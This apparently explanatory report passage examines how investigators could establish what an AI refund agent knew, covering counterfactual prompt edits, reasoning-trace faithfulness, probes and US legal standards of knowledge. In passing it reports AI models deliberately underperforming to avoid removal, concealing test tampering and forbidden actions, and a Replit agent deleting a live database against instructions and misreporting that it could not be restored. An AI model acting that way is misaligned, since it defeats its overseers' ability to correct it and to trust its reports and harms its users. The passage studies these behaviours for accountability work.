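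Detecting a large effect takes few samples. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested edits to prompts with 30 responses for each version. At that sample size and with the same rates, the interval for the fraud warning would be 0.59 ± 0.20, which still shows a clear effect. But estimating a rate difference to within five percentage points can take almost 800 samples per version. Investigators should also decide in advance which edits to test. If they try 20 edits that have no effect, about one will probably look significant at the 95% level.

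In some of the other 88 samples with the warning, the model may have asked for more information rather than refused, and it might have approved the refund one call later. To follow these runs further, the investigator needs tool outputs that the record doesn't contain. Khatchadourian notes that a fixed list of recorded responses isn't enough if the agent asks different questions. Copies of the shop's databases as they stood on 3 March could supply realistic answers.

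### Edits that change too much or too little

Restoring only line 52 would leave the account history jumping from line 40 to line 52, and the model might react to the gap. Restoring all 21 missing lines avoids this but adds 20 other entries, any of which could affect the decision. For a cleaner test, the investigator can compare two complete histories, one with the fraud warning and one with a routine entry of similar length in its place. Comparing the history that has the routine entry with the original context then shows whether the other missing lines mattered.

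Unnatural text can also hide a real effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning to discourage them from blackmailing someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences had little effect on average, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. This matters less for line 52, which is genuine tool output, than for a warning the investigator invents.

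An edit may also fail to change what the investigator intended. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, studied a test in which DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly at maths after reading that a high score would lead to its removal. They suspected it had misunderstood what the user wanted, so they added a sentence saying the goal was to measure its full ability. The model still underperformed in 35% of runs, often after acknowledging the sentence and reasoning around it. More thorough edits reduced the rate to about 6%. An investigator who had tried only the first edit would have underestimated how much the misunderstanding mattered.

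The measured rates are therefore more certain than any explanation of them. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured outcomes as established. If line 52 read "ALERT: suspected fraud, do not pay", for example, the model might have responded to the instruction not to pay rather than to the evidence of fraud. Testing several wordings would help show which it was.

### Causes that overlap

One cause of a decision can hide the effect of another. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email and gave it a document showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model often disclosed this to the investors. After Aditya and Gerson had removed several other reasons to disclose it, changing the country to Sweden reduced the disclosure rate from 18% to 13%. When they also removed a cue that the email was misleading, the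 same change reduced the rate from 19% to 3%. An investigator who tested the country only with that cue present might have concluded that the country didn't matter.

The refund case may have the same problem, because either the fraud warning or the new 500-euro limit could have stopped the payment. With more invented numbers:

| Information given to the model | Approvals in 100 samples |
|---|---|
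| As recorded | 71 |
| Fraud warning restored | 12 |
| New limit in place of the old one | 9 |
| Both corrections | 2 |

Adding the warning alone prevents 59 of the 71 approvals, and adding the new limit alone prevents 62. Together these figures add up to 121, which is more than the total number of approvals. The vendor could argue that cutting the warning made almost no difference, since with the right limit in place the warning would have prevented only 7 more approvals. The shop could make the same argument about its outdated index.

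For failures with several causes, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the investigator could add the factors. The warning contributes 59 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, for an average of 33. The new limit contributes 62 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, for an average of 36. The two averages add up to 69, the total effect of both corrections, so nothing is counted twice. A court does not have to divide responsibility in the same way.

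### A newer model in place of the original

If the provider has retired the original model, the investigator may have to test a newer one, and the size of an effect can differ greatly between models. Aditya and Gerson gave several models a test, during which the models found a note explaining that someone had tampered with the test. When the note came from an earlier copy of the model, DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When it came from an employee, the rate fell to 7.4%. In the other models, the same change cut the rate by half at most.

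A newer model might also give more weight to fraud warnings, which would exaggerate the effect of the cut. But if line 52 strongly affects the output of several different models, it becomes more plausible that it would have strongly affected the original model's output too.

### From a rate to a single decision

Even with the original model, the samples show only how often the agent tends to approve the refund, while a dispute is usually about one payment. Some of the runs that approved the refund without the warning might also have approved it with the warning, but the two approval rates limit how many. If 100 runs were each carried out once without the warning and once with it, using the same random draws, the measured rates imply that 71 would approve without it and 12 with it. At most 12 of the 71 would have approved anyway, so the warning would have stopped at least 59 of them (83%),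 and possibly all. The true minimum could be somewhat lower because the measured rates are estimates.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) proposes a way to estimate what one particular run would have produced with a different prompt. The software keeps the random numbers it used to choose each token, then uses them again with the changed prompt. The estimate depends partly on a convention, because once the two texts differ, the same random numbers apply to different choices. The shop can't use this method because nobody recorded the random numbers behind the approval. It can argue that the warning would very probably have stopped this payment, but it can't prove that it would have.

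## Whether the agent took in what was in its context

The refund agent's context contained the note about the earlier refund (fact A), and the agent approved the payment anyway. It may have overlooked the note or misread it as referring to another item. It may also have understood the note and disregarded it, perhaps because its instructions strongly emphasised satisfying customers.

Each of these faults has a different fix. The shop could move an overlooked note somewhere more prominent, or add an item number to a note the agent misread. If the agent disregards notes it has understood, the shop probably needs ordinary code that blocks second refunds. Removing the note and sampling again would show whether the note affected the approval rate, but this may not distinguish misreading from disregard, because the note could lower the rate a little in either case.

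In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge and then telling the customer. The agents often failed because they stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the evidence. Once they had it, they usually carried out single actions correctly.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) found many cases like fact A in an audit of 100 failed runs. In 72 of the runs, the main fault was that the agent mishandled evidence about what the task required. In 21, the agent ran a check that printed the violation but never corrected it. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore evidence overall.

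### A formal test for a context miss

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, use the term "context miss" for a failure in which an agent overlooks relevant information from its history. Their software, AgentScope, turns a log into a graph of steps and has a language model check the steps against formal conditions. A step is a context miss if either of these holds:

- infoPresent(claim, earlier context): the agent claims that information is missing, but the earlier context contains it.
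- confidentUngrounded(output, earlier context): the agent reaches a definite conclusion without citing support from the context.

If the agent claims that information is missing and it is, the failure counts as "insufficient context" instead. If an action contradicts the reasoning just before it, the failure is an "action mismatch". For example, if the trace concluded that the shop should refuse and the agent then requested a refund, that would be an action mismatch. The trace would also be good evidence that the agent had recognised the note.

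The written definition of a context miss covers any failure to use available context when the agent needed it, such as overlooking a note, but the formula checks only steps where the agent claims that something is missing. The refund agent made no such claim, so the test as written would skip its approval. An investigator could extend the second condition to every step that moves money. The test would then flag an approval with no stated grounds, even if the agent had taken the note into account without citing it.

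The software is also often wrong about the type of failure. Bi and colleagues planted ten types of failure in 303 logs. AgentScope identified the right type in at most 46% of cases, even though their measure counts a case as correct if any of the types the software predicts is right. A language model that read the whole log was right in 18% to 21% of cases. Such tools can help an investigator find steps worth examining, but their labels are weak evidence about any one step. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has separate categories for tool results that agents ignored and results they misread, which is closer to what the shop needs to know.

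### How reliably models use long contexts

The vendor might argue that the agent missed the note because its context was long. Older research supports this. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from 2024: models did worse when the critical information was in the middle of the context, and most models could effectively use no more than about half the context length their developers claimed.

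Newer models are much better at finding a single fact. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. At that length, the leading hosted models scored close to the maximum on recall, where the answer is somewhere in the text. They did much worse at state tracking, working out how things stand after a long series of changes. On some of these tasks they were no better than simple strategies such as guessing. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, though a real agent often could use it.

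If the agent could read directly in the note that the shop had refunded this item, it would mostly need to recall that fact. If it had to work out from a long series of partial refunds and exchanges that the shop owed nothing more, the task would require state tracking, and an error would be less surprising.

Qin and colleagues found that longer contexts lower scores more when the relevant passages are far apart. They used 6,550 questions with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Moving from a fairly short context to a fairly long one lowered scores by about 2.0 percentage points when the evidence was scattered and 1.1 points when it was close together. These differences are small, although they describe the drop for scattered evidence as sharp.

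The position of information in the context still affects how well some models use it. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three current models were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle, even in contexts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that, at 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% when its task was at the end of the context and 8% when it was in the middle. Task difficulty also affects accuracy. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that leading models did well on easier tasks, but their scores fell steeply on harder ones.

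The refund agent's context held a few documents and 40 lines of account history, so length is a fairly weak explanation for its error. An investigator can check this by testing the same model with the note in its original position and then near the end of the context.

Instructions can also lose their effect while they remain in the context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules early in a session and added about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16, though it included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B showed almost no decline. The rules were trivial, and Gamage did not test whether bans on harmful actions fade too. If they do, checking that an agent still follows its positive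 instructions would not show that it still follows a rule against refunding twice.

### What a reasoning trace is evidence of

The most obvious place to look for signs of recognition is the text the model wrote before it acted. Researchers test how complete such text is by using hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the text the model wrote acknowledges the hint.

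Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hints in their traces in 69.7% of those cases. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two more models.

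| Model | Traces that acknowledged the hint | Study |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | Young |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4% | Jia and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | Young |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | Young |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | Young |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 54.3% | Jia and colleagues |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | Young |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Chen and colleagues |

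The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the method matters. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the hosted model may have changed. The choice of judge also matters. One way of classifying Qwen3.5-27B's traces gave 68.3% and another gave 98.9%. An investigator therefore shouldn't apply any of these percentages directly to a different agent.

Models also acknowledged some types of hint far more often than others. They acknowledged information from unauthorised access to an answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a claim that they had given the same answer before in only 35.5%. A customer who writes "you already agreed to this refund last week" applies similar pressure, and the agent might well leave that claim out of its trace.

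The trace is usually a better source than the final answer. In a rough count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A shop that kept only its agent's messages to customers would lose most of this kind of evidence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these experiments are too harsh on reasoning traces. A trace can leave out the hint and still be faithful, they argue, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, because a short text can't describe all of a model's computation. They support this with three main findings, mostly from small models.

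First, they took traces that never mentioned the hint and replaced them with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so in those cases the trace had contributed to the answer. Second, they sampled repeatedly and measured how often at least one of *k* traces mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this rate rose to almost 90% for one model at 16 attempts. With hints hidden in metadata, it barely rose for the small models.

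Third, they measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the trace:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | prompt with hint, original trace) − P(hinted answer | original prompt, original trace)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original prompt, trace written with hint) − P(hinted answer | original prompt, original trace)

In the small models, the indirect effect of the professor hint was above zero on every task, so the hint had shaped the reasoning even though the traces didn't mention it.

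The second finding is weaker than it looks, because even a model that mentions the hint in only 10% of its traces has an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance alone would not explain why the figure rises for some hints and stays flat for others. Their automated judge was also poor at detecting mentions, although the first finding held when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words. Even if their argument is right, it gives an investigator no reason to conclude that an agent missed something because its trace doesn't mention it. If traces leave things out because they are compressed, the refund agent's trace could omit the note for the same reason.

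Even a detailed trace doesn't show which of its sentences affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a reasoning step by how much it changed the probability that the model would reach its original final answer. They estimated that probability by letting the model continue 50 times from each point in the trace. In one maths problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. Only the second remark changed the probability, raising it from about 52% to 94%.

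Du and colleagues then asked language models to identify the important steps from the text. The best untrained judge scored one-ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements allowed. Judges trained for the task did much better on wrong answers but still did poorly on correct ones. The experiments used small Qwen models and mostly maths problems, so the gap may differ for a commercial agent. The results are still a good reason to doubt a reviewer who picks out one sentence of the refund trace as the cause of the approval.

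Given these results, an explicit statement in a trace is far more informative than an omission. Suppose the refund trace reads, "The note says we already refunded this, but the customer is upset, so I'll approve it." This is strong evidence that the model recognised the note, since a model that had missed it would hardly ever describe it correctly. If the trace doesn't mention the note, the model may have missed it or may have left it out.

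A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose the investigator starts with even odds that the agent missed the note, and that an agent that missed it would mention it in only 1% of traces. If a model mentions what it recognises only 25% of the time, then after a silent trace:

P(missed | silent) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 57%

If the trace mentions the note, the probability that the agent recognised it is about 96%. If the model mentions what it recognises 70% of the time, the probability is 99% when the trace mentions the note and 77% when it doesn't. These figures are only illustrations, because the experiments measure how often models mention hints that changed their answers, and a model may mention a note it disregards more or less often than it mentions such hints.

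A mention in the trace shows that the model noticed something, but not why it then acted as it did. If the model wrote that the note probably refers to another item, it may have misread the note, or it may have found a convenient justification for an approval that was already likely. The investigator can test this by adding the item number to the note and rerunning the model. If the approvals stop, misreading becomes the more plausible explanation.

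### Asking the agent afterwards

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". It also told him he couldn't restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

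The agent's explanation that it "panicked", which much of the press coverage repeated, came from a later model call. The context for that call contained the earlier transcript and Lemkin's question, and the model produced a likely continuation of that text. People who break a rule and destroy something often say they panicked, so a model trained on human writing could produce this explanation whatever had led to the deletion. The question may also influence the answer. "Why did you ignore the freeze?" implies that the agent noticed the instruction and chose to ignore it.

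The later call has some access to the earlier computation. When the same model processes the same transcript, it recomputes nearly the same internal states for that text, or the server reuses stored ones. Information about the decision could therefore still be available, unless the scaffold has removed the reasoning or compacted the session. Whether models can report this information accurately is an empirical question.

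In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's computation and asked whether the model noticed anything. In some circumstances, the model noticed the change and named the concept. Some models could also use their earlier internal states to tell their own output from text that someone else had written in their name. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey describes the pattern across models as complex.

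In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such results show real introspection. They re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did, so the models may not have used any private information. In the other, models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to the input, so they may have noticed only that something was odd.

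*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies four criteria to a model's report about itself. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state it describes changes. The state's influence on the report must not pass through text the model has already written. The report must also come from some representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. The study found evidence of reports that meet these criteria in a controlled task. Nobody has shown that the Replit agent's explanation was even accurate.

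The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on such privileged access mixed and notes that people have a similar problem. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) found that participants in experiments confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

An agent's explanation is most useful for suggesting things to check. If the refund agent says it thought the note referred to another item, the investigator can rerun the task with a clearer note. The investigator can also give the transcript to a different model and ask why the agent acted as it did. If that model's explanation is equally good, the agent's own account probably adds little to what anyone could infer from the log.

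### Measuring inside the model

A third source of evidence is the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text or the answer from them. To build one for fact A, a researcher would write several hundred refund cases, half of which state that the shop has already refunded the item. The researcher runs the model on each case and saves the activations *h* at a chosen layer. Training then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* for the formula:

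P(already refunded | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the probe works on cases it wasn't trained on, the researcher runs the recorded context of the refund decision through the same model and applies the probe to the activations just before the approval.

If only the positive training cases contain the word "already", the probe may learn to detect that word. Including cases in which the shop refunded a different item forces the probe to distinguish between the two refunds, which would also help to detect a misreading. A high reading would then suggest that the model had connected the refund to the right item. A low reading is weaker evidence that it hadn't, because the model may have stored the information in a form the probe can't detect.

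A high probe reading also doesn't show that the model used the information. To test that, the researcher can alter the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the approval rate changes. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes earlier work that trained two probes, one to predict the correct answer to a question and one to predict the answer the model would choose. If probes like these indicate that the item has been refunded and that the model will approve anyway, it is more plausible that the model disregarded the refund than that it overlooked it.

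Probes can sometimes reveal what a trace leaves out. The same paper reports that probes did about as well as a separate model that read the whole trace at predicting whether a model would use an inserted hint. Probes applied after the reasoning was complete did better. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the model's internal computation into words at each token and use the results to detect unfaithful reasoning.

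Anthropic has used internal measurements on transcripts of actual misbehaviour. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's tests and risks, describes rare cases in which earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Researchers found that internal features associated with concealment were active during these episodes, even where the model's text left its awareness unclear. This is better evidence than the text alone, but researchers label a feature by looking at the kinds of text that activate it, so a "concealment" feature might respond to text about concealment as well as to actual attempts to conceal something.

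All these methods require the model's weights, so the shop can't use them on a hosted model and would depend on the provider, which may have an interest in the result. If the provider has kept the model version that made the decision, it doesn't need saved activations, because it can recompute them from the recorded context and output.

### Thought logging and machine belief

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a much more ambitious goal, "thought logging", in which software would continuously record an AI system's relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes. For the refund decision, such a log might include "believes: the shop has refunded this item, 90%" and "goal: resolve the complaint quickly". An investigator could then look up whether the agent had recognised the note.

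Nobody can yet build a thought log, which would have to cover whatever the agent happened to think. A probe detects only what its designer thought to look for. Other methods find many features without a list prepared in advance, but these features usually correspond to concepts such as "refund" rather than complete statements such as "the shop has refunded this item". The log would also have to distinguish statements the agent believed from those it merely considered or wanted to be true. Researchers would need a theory of what makes an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another, and philosophers disagree about this.

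They also disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. On one view, associated with Daniel Dennett, a system believes something if treating it as a believer is a good way to predict its behaviour. By that standard many agents have beliefs, but it is awkward to say that the refund agent believed the item had been refunded, since it acted as if it hadn't. Others require an internal state that plays the right role. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that this state should be accurate, coherent and uniform across topics, and that the model should use it to produce its output. An activation pattern that encoded the note but had no effect on the approval would fail the last condition. Sceptics argue that predicting text doesn't give a model the contact with the world that belief requires, whatever its activations encode.

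Knowledge usually requires a belief that is also true and well founded. An investigator can avoid much of the dispute over whether machines can know things by reporting separately that the note was in the context, whether the model's activations encoded it, and whether removing it changed the approval rate. Each finding would mean the same thing to people on either side of the dispute.

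## What the law means by knowledge

Courts have always had to decide what people knew without being able to observe it. They rarely need a general theory of knowledge, because each law sets its own standard. One law may require that a person was fully aware of a fact, while another requires only that a careful person would have found it out. The same log can therefore be decisive evidence under one standard and nearly worthless under another. Lawyers use the term "scienter", mostly in fraud cases, for the guilty state of mind that a rule requires.

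US legislators and judges developed the standards below with people in mind. Whether a machine's state can count as a company's knowledge is a separate question.

### From purpose to negligence

Many US states have drawn on the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962, for their criminal laws. The code ranks four states of mind. Suppose a law punished anyone who pays a refund that the shop does not owe, and a human clerk, not the agent, had approved the 900-euro refund.

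- Purpose: the clerk's conscious aim is to give the customer money that the shop does not owe.
- Knowledge: the clerk is aware that the shop does not owe the money. For the results of an act, such as a loss, the person must be aware that they are practically certain to follow.
- Recklessness: the clerk is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the shop does not owe the money, and consciously disregards it. Doing so must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
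- Negligence: the clerk is not aware of that risk but should be, and the failure to notice it is a gross departure from reasonable care.

Recklessness and negligence can involve the same risk, but they differ in whether the person was aware of it. Negligence is easier to prove in ordinary civil cases than under the Code, because the failure to take reasonable care need not be gross.

Proof of a higher mental state also satisfies a requirement for any lower one, so a clerk who knew the money was not owed can't escape a charge of recklessness by arguing that he had no doubt to disregard. The Code applies the required mental state to each element of an offence separately. For example, a clerk may know that the payment is 900 euros but be negligent about whether the shop has already refunded the item. An investigator therefore has to ask what the person knew about each relevant fact.

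Under the Code, a person also knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". A clerk who thinks an earlier refund is very likely, and approves the payment without opening the file, would count as knowing about the refund. A clerk who honestly believes that the note refers to another item would not, even if that belief is careless. The Code sets no numerical threshold for a high probability.

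### Wilful blindness

Courts now use the term wilful blindness when a person suspects the truth but deliberately avoids confirming it. In *Spurr v. United States* (1899), a bank officer was charged with wilfully certifying a cheque that the customer's account could not cover. The court held that an officer who deliberately avoided finding out whether the customer had the money would be acting wilfully.

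The US Supreme Court (2011) set out its modern form in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*. A company called Pentalpha had copied SEB's deep fryer and supplied the copies to Sunbeam, which sold them in the United States. SEB had a US patent, and Pentalpha was liable for encouraging the sales only if it knew that they infringed a patent. The court held that wilful blindness could take the place of knowledge if two requirements were met:

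1. The defendant believed that there was a high probability that the fact existed.
2. The defendant took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

A lower court had accepted deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too weak, because it required neither a belief that a fact was highly likely to be true nor an active effort to avoid confirming it. The Court still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha. The company had copied a fryer made for sale overseas, and its chief executive, who held many US patents, knew that such products usually carry no US patent markings. He then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that the product was a copy. The Court could think of no motive for withholding this except to be able to deny knowledge later.

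Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a law by analogy. He said that someone can believe infringement is highly probable and still conclude that their product does not infringe. The Model Penal Code makes an exception for people who actually hold such a contrary belief, but the two requirements in *Global-Tech* don't mention one. Kennedy also doubted that the wilfully blind are always as blameworthy as those who know, since people may have good reasons for not finding something out. An operator that leaves customers' messages out of its logs to protect their privacy is a plausible example.

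### SuperValu and belief at the time of the act

Under the False Claims Act, people and companies are liable if they "knowingly" submit false claims for payment to the US government. The act defines "knowingly" to cover actual knowledge that the information is false, as well as deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. Nobody has to prove a specific intent to defraud.

The leading case on this definition is the Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). Government health programmes often paid a pharmacy no more for a drug than the "usual and customary" price it charged the public. After Walmart began selling many drugs for $4 in 2006, the SuperValu and Safeway chains offered large discounts to compete, but kept reporting their higher retail prices. Private claimants sued on the government's behalf.

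The United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023) reproduces the full opinion, which describes the claimants' evidence. From 2008 to 2012, Safeway charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug, while reporting prices as high as $108. In 2006, a company that managed drug benefits had told both chains that "usual and customary" meant the discounted price. SuperValu executives called their discount programme a "stealthy approach" in emails. In one document, Safeway told employees to match Walmart's prices but not to put this in writing to stores.

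The lower courts ruled for the pharmacies without a trial. They reasoned that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it to mean retail prices. On that view, it did not matter whether anyone at SuperValu or Safeway had actually read it that way.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, not what a reasonable person might have believed or what the defendant came to think afterwards. A company that thought its claims were false can't defend itself with an innocent interpretation its lawyers devise later.

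The pharmacies argued that nobody can know the meaning of an ambiguous phrase, and that the most they could have done was guess correctly. The court answered with the example of a road sign that reads "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". A driver may have no idea what that means. But if a police officer told the driver that morning that anything over 50 miles per hour was unreasonable, and all the other cars are going at 48, the driver knows what the sign means, or at least knows of a serious risk that going faster is unreasonable. The driver could hardly argue that someone else might have thought 80 was allowed.

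The pharmacies also relied on *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), in which the court had accepted a company's reading of a credit-reporting law as a defence because the reading was not objectively unreasonable. The court replied that *Safeco* concerned a different word, "willfully", in a different law, and had not created a general defence for beliefs nobody held at the time. The pharmacies also argued that a false statement about the law is not fraud. The court answered that they had made a statement of fact by reporting their own prices, and had not offered a legal definition of "usual and customary".

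The court did not decide whether SuperValu or Safeway had known their claims were false, and sent the cases back. It accepted that an honest misreading of the phrase might have been forgivable. It also left open whether recklessness under the act includes ignoring a risk so obvious that the defendant should have known of it.

Four days after the ruling, the United States cited it in another case, against the insurer Cigna, which had argued that the rules it was accused of breaking were ambiguous.

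The ruling makes the dated record more important to an investigator than later explanations. Later evidence still has some value if it shows what someone believed earlier. An email from the clerk on 4 March saying "I saw it had been refunded already" would be strong evidence of what the clerk knew on 3 March, but a theory about the refund policy that first appears in a lawyer's letter in June would not be.

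### Securities fraud

The main US rule against securities fraud requires more than carelessness. In *Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), investors who had lost money to a fraud by the president of a brokerage firm sued the firm's auditors, Ernst & Ernst, for failing to discover it. The president let no one else open his mail, and the investors argued that a proper audit would have uncovered this practice and exposed the fraud. The Supreme Court held that investors could not sue under the rule without alleging an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, so it was not enough that the auditors should have discovered the fraud. The court left open whether recklessness would be enough. Federal appeals courts have since accepted it, though they differ on how extreme it must be.

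A 1995 law also requires investors to state facts supporting a "strong inference" of scienter at the start of a case. The Harvard Law Review's *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act "Strong Inference" Pleading Standard* (2007) describes how appeals courts then disagreed about how strong the inference had to be. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd* (2007), ruling that a judge must consider innocent explanations as well as guilty ones. The case can continue only if a reasonable person would find the inference of scienter cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing one.

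Suppose a company tells investors that its refund agents never pay the same refund twice. If the investors can show only that reports of double payments were in a company database, the innocent explanation, that nobody senior had read them, is probably more compelling. If an executive received such a report the day before making the statement, the inference of scienter is much stronger. Investors usually have to meet this standard without the company's internal logs, because the 1995 law normally suspends the exchange of evidence while a judge considers whether to dismiss the case.

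### Information received and information known

Civil law often distinguishes actual knowledge, which means being aware of a fact, from constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone who failed to learn what a reasonably diligent person would have learned. In *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), the Supreme Court applied this distinction to a problem much like that of a note in an agent's context.

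Christopher Sulyma worked at Intel from 2010 to 2012 and took part in two of its retirement plans. In 2015 he sued the people who ran the plans, arguing that they had put too much money into hedge funds and other expensive investments. He had six years to sue, but only three if he had "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach. In November 2011 Intel had emailed him about a notice, posted on a website, that gave the percentage invested in each type of asset. He had visited the site repeatedly, according to its records, but he testified that he did not remember reviewing the notice and had not known about the hedge funds.

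Intel argued that Sulyma had actual knowledge once he received the documents, because he could have read them with reasonable effort. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was constructive knowledge, and that a person unaware of a fact lacks actual knowledge of it, "however close at hand the fact might be". Intel objected that people could then simply deny having read anything. The court conceded that its reading might greatly weaken the three-year limit, but left that problem to Congress.

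Such denials can still be rebutted after the decision. Relevant evidence includes proof that the person received a document, electronic records showing that they viewed it, and evidence that they acted on it. *Justices unanimously side with retirement-plan participant in plain reading of "actual knowledge"* (Shnitser, 2020) describes this part of the opinion as a roadmap for proving knowledge in future cases, partly with data on how people use electronic documents. Intel could also have argued wilful blindness, but it had not tried to prove awareness in any of these ways.

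### Inferring a state of mind

In all these cases, the evidence of knowledge was circumstantial. Proof that someone received the information is usually the weakest kind, because people overlook things. Behaviour that makes sense only if the person knew the fact is much stronger. If Sulyma had moved his savings out of the hedge funds the day after receiving the notice, his denial would have been hard to believe. Concealment, such as Pentalpha's silence towards its lawyer, is strong evidence for the same reason.

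The required strength of the inference depends on the type of case. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that the required state of mind was more likely than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the earlier illustration about fact A, a reasoning trace that did not mention the note left the probability that the agent had recognised it at 43% or lower. If the same figure applied to a person, that trace alone would not prove knowledge even in a civil case.

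### Which records bear on which standard

| Standard | Records that would tend to prove it | Records that would tend to disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Instructions or reasoning that state the harm as a goal | Instructions and reasoning aimed at something else |
| Actual knowledge | The fact in the context, with a mention in the trace or an action that responds to it | A complete context without the fact, if the fact was also too recent or private to be in the weights |
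| Wilful blindness | A change history showing that someone switched off a filter or log after signs of trouble, with messages about why | A setting that predates any sign of trouble, or a documented reason such as cost or privacy |
| Recklessness | A warning in the context, or a doubt in the trace, followed by the action without a check | Checks that the agent made, or a context with no sign of risk |
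| Negligence or constructive knowledge | A working tool, permission to use it, proof of what a query would have returned, and a reason to check | Outage logs, or database dates showing that nobody had entered the fact yet |

As evidence of actual knowledge, the text in the context is roughly comparable to Intel's website records. It shows what the agent received, but other evidence is needed to show that the agent recognised it. If the complete context does not contain a fact, that is more conclusive evidence that the agent did not know it, provided that the agent could not have inferred it from the rest.

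A missing log entry is ambiguous, because the operator may never have changed a default setting. The gap looks much worse if an engineer turned off text capture the day after customers complained about double refunds and wrote that it was "better not to have this in writing". Even then, a court would need evidence that the engineer believed there was a high probability of wrongful payments. Turning off a filter or log before a decision can keep the operator from learning something, while deleting the log afterwards raises the separate problem of destroyed evidence.

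### The refund with a human clerk

Suppose a clerk at the shop had in front of them on 3 March exactly what the agent had in its context, and approved the 900 euros.

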